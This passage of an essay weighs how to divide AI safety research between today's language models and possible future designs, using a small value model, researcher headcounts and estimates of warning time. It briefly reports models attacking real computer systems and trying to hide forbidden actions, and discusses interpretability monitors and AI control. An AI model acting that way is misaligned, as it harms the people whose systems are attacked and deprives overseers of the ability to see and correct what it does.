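But no computer can run the ideal agent, because the calculation never ends. Every real system takes shortcuts, and many safety problems depend on which ones it takes. The theory cannot predict, for instance, whether a network will write down its reasoning. Genewein and colleagues themselves call the likely form of AGI "more concrete than ever (but not certain)". That is a good reason to devote much of the available effort to known designs.

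All three programmes face the objection that nobody can study a system that nobody has conceived. This is true of its internal workings, since nobody can probe an unknown network or look for its circuits, but people can still prepare for such a system. In 1976, long before anyone knew of the gene-editing protein Cas9, the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines that sorted experiments with altered DNA by how dangerous the results might be. After many revisions, the guidelines still cover laboratories that use Cas9. Rules about who may release a powerful AI system, and tests of what it does, could similarly outlast a change of design.

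### What each kind of work is worth

A small model helps to show what these disagreements are about. Let *p* be the probability that the current paradigm reaches transformative capability first. Let *r* be the share of its value that design-specific work keeps if something else gets there first. Compared with a world in which the current paradigm is certain to win, the work is then worth

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

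If *p* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.3, this is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.86. A pessimist about language models who chose 0.4 and 0.1 would get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.46.

Suppose that general work, such as theory or rules that apply to any design, is worth 0.5 whichever approach wins. The optimist should then prefer design-specific work by a wide margin, and the pessimist should slightly prefer general work. If each extra researcher added as much as the last, the optimist would assign every researcher to language models and the pessimist would assign none.

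Extra researchers usually add less than earlier ones, because the first few take the best problems. Suppose that results grow with the square root of the number of people, so that four times as many people produce twice as much. With *x* people on design-specific work worth *A* and *y* people on general work worth *B*, the total is

*A*√*x* + *B*√*y*

The best division is the one in which moving a person either way gains nothing. That happens when *A*/√*x* equals *B*/√*y*, so *x*/*y* should be (*A*/*B*)². With *B* at 0.5, the model gives these divisions:

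| *p* | *r* | Value of design-specific work | Best share of researchers on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 57% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 46% |

People who disagree completely about language models should therefore disagree much less about how to divide safety research. Even the pessimist would keep nearly half of it on today's models, and the optimist would put a quarter of it on other kinds of systems.

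Christiano's point about timing favours design-specific work. If the current paradigm has a probability *p* of 0.4 of reaching transformative capability first, but work is ten times as valuable in that case because it would happen soon, then the effective weight on that case is 4/(4 + 0.6), or about 0.87. This is an extreme case, since a new paradigm could also arrive early.

The 0.5 for general work is the least well-supported number. Someone who thinks agent foundations has produced almost nothing usable might put it at 0.1, which would make the optimist's best share for design-specific work about 99%.

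### Where the researchers are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. It lists them by organisation and gives each organisation a single category. Adding up the groups that were still active gives these totals:

| Category | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Mixed or miscellaneous technical work | 190 |
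| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Language model safety | 82 |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 29 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Brain-like AI | 1 |
| All others | 72 |

The one person under brain-like AI is Byrnes. The eight in agent foundations work at three small organisations.

These figures are rough. The number for each group is an intuitive guess based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and one commenter thought the total might be too low by 50% to 100%. Arb Research, which spent only about two hours on each entry, estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment" alone (improving a model by repeatedly adjusting its outputs) and that 100 to 200 try to reverse-engineer networks. The imbalance is similar in published papers. The three largest machine learning conferences accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety between 2019 and 2026, of which 657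 were about interpretability and 27 about agent foundations, although agent foundations researchers often publish elsewhere.

If only the nine people in the agent foundations and brain-like AI rows do general work, the optimist's model justifies the present division only when general work is worth about 0.11, or roughly an eighth as much as design-specific work. Some informed people hold this harsh view of general work.

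This definition of general work is also odd, because Byrnes has bet on a particular design, while people who test behaviour from outside could apply much of what they know to any system. If the 100 people in evaluations also count as general researchers, the present division makes sense if general work is worth about 0.40. So the field may be sensibly divided between studying today's models and testing behaviour, but still have far too few people thinking about how a system that isn't a language model would differ.

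Neglect is a reason to enter an area, because even the tenth researcher there can still take one of its better problems. But an area may also be neglected because others looked at it and found little to do. MIRI's departure from agent foundations is evidence of this, since its staff knew the area better than almost anyone. Nobody has tried brain-like AI safety on a similar scale, so its neglect is weaker evidence that there is little to do.

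### How much warning there would be

Researchers don't have to divide their effort once and for all. If a new approach takes years to mature, people who now study language models can move to it. Let *m* be the share of the lost value that they can recover by moving in time. Design-specific work, with the option of moving later, is then worth

*p* + (1 − *p*)(*r* + *m*(1 − *r*))

For the pessimist (*p* = 0.4, *r* = 0.1), recovering half of the loss raises the value from 0.46 to 0.73. With no warning, the value stays at 0.46. Whether to prepare for unknown systems now therefore depends on both how likely one is and how suddenly it would arrive.

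The transformer gives some idea of how long safety research takes to move to a new approach. Its inventors published it in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues applied preference learning to a transformer two years later. Elhage and colleagues took more than four years from the transformer's publication to publish their mathematical framework for transformer circuits, and ChatGPT came out a year after that. Safety researchers had enough time in this case, but if a new approach matured in two years, they would have preference learning only just in time and no circuit analysis.

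Byrnes expects very little warning. If only 30 person-years of work separate the first impressive brain-like system from superintelligence, as he suggests, a team of 60 could finish in six months.

Greenblatt thinks the first working version would be inefficient, and people would run it on an enormous cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. He uses Go as a guide. The AlphaZero family of programs learned the game from scratch, and each tenfold increase in computing power improved their play by two to four standard deviations of human skill. (A player two standard deviations above the median beats about 98% of others.) At that rate, going from a skilled human player to far beyond the best would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Greenblatt expects slower progress in practice, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold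 increase around the level of top humans. If that held over the whole range, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

With effective computing power growing about tenfold a year, the climb would take between one and a half and two and a half years at AlphaZero's rate, and about four and a half at Greenblatt's. But a company that had tested a new approach on a small cluster could move it to its largest data centre and gain a factor of 1,000 in one step, the equivalent of three years of growth.

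Several signs would suggest that a shift was under way:

- A design that isn't a transformer needs less computing power for the same result in small experiments, and its lead grows with scale, as the transformer's lead over older networks did.
- A leading company gives such a design a very large training run, or orders chips that suit it and don't suit transformers.
- A system without a pretrained language model inside does well at something language models still do badly, such as unfamiliar physical tasks.
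- Released systems keep changing their parameters as they work, or do much more of their reasoning between written words.

The first sign would probably appear earliest but be the least reliable, since many designs look good in small experiments. Jensen and colleagues warn that successors to a dominant paradigm are often obvious only in retrospect. Researchers are exploiting what already works, and the limits of the old approach become clear late.

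A safety group can respond with little work to weak evidence that a new design might replace the transformer. Paulo and colleagues tested probes and steering on Mamba without waiting to see whether it would. If a few people did the same for every promising new design, the field would know early which of its methods would fail if one of those designs became standard.

Outsiders might see none of these signs if a company kept the design secret. The public learned about the looping in GPT-6 Astra from a news report, after OpenAI had built the model. A company's own staff could have a year or more of extra warning compared with everyone else, which is one argument for Redwood Research's proposal that companies disclose architectural changes.

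### Two teams that chose the near term

Anthropic's interpretability team has recently moved towards work on today's systems. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to concentrate on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

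Lindsey gives three main reasons. Anthropic needs interpretability to catch misbehaviour during training and use. Reading outputs and written reasoning may become less effective, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. And after models attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". The team's tools already support monitors on Anthropic's products, though the team doesn't yet trust them as a main defence.

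Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change almost exactly a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it can help solve directly, with experiments to measure its progress.

Work that produces benefits within 18 months is a bet on the systems of 2027 and early 2028, which is reasonable for anyone who expects the current paradigm to reach transformative capability soon. The work may also transfer better than expected. Monitors that read activations are similar to probes, which have moved between designs much better than detailed circuits have. Anthropic may therefore have raised the model's *r* as well as bringing the benefits forward.

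A field that stops doing detailed work with no immediate use may have fewer general procedures to carry over next time. Another drawback is that both teams made the same choice. Diminishing returns apply to the whole field, so a move that makes sense for one team makes less sense once another large team has made it. The field hasn't abandoned reverse engineering, though, since many people elsewhere still do it.

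Companies have unique access to their own models and need them to behave well this year, so they are also the wrong place to look for most of the research on unknown systems. Governments and charities have more freedom. Jensen and colleagues recommend that public funders support both the current paradigm and its possible replacements, and they credit this balance with every past paradigm shift in AI. That gives funders too much credit, since ARPA turned down Rosenblatt. Their recommendation concerns AI research in general, but the argument is stronger for safety, because a company can sell a better design, while nobody makes money from a safety method for a system that doesn't exist.

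Much of the charitable money currently comes from Coefficient Giving, which appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the conference papers on safety. The next charitable funder appears in 10. The amount of work on unknown systems may therefore depend a good deal on what a few people at Coefficient Giving think *p* is.

### Using today's models to study their successors

Some researchers think that safety work on language models will be useful even if something else replaces them, because language models will do much of the work on the replacement. Arb Research has a separate heading for research that uses existing models to improve and align later ones. Its list of papers on AI control, which aims to get useful work safely from models that might be untrustworthy, includes Greenblatt's *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work*.

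On this view, the work is valuable even if its probes and monitors don't transfer to new systems. If a new kind of network appeared in 2029, thousands of language model agents could fit probes to it, search for its circuits and write tests for it within weeks. It took people more than four years to get from the transformer to a mathematical framework for its circuits, and agents might do the equivalent in months. The agents would need to be trustworthy, though, and people who work on language models are trying to make them so now.

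The model can include this by raising *m*, the share of the lost value that researchers recover after the new approach appears. If agents raised *m* from 0.2 to 0.6, the pessimist's value for design-specific work would rise from 0.57 to 0.78. A short warning would also be less of a problem, because the agents could do years of human work in that time. Even Byrnes's six months might be enough for a good deal of research, if the agents were good at it.

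AI agents may not be good at judging whether a safety argument about an unfamiliar design is sound. Language models have improved fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, and no program can check such an argument. If the agents shared a blind spot, thousands of them would make the same mistake, and the people reviewing their work would know no more about the new system than the agents did. The people building the new system would also have access to the same agents, and they can see at once whether a change has made it more capable.
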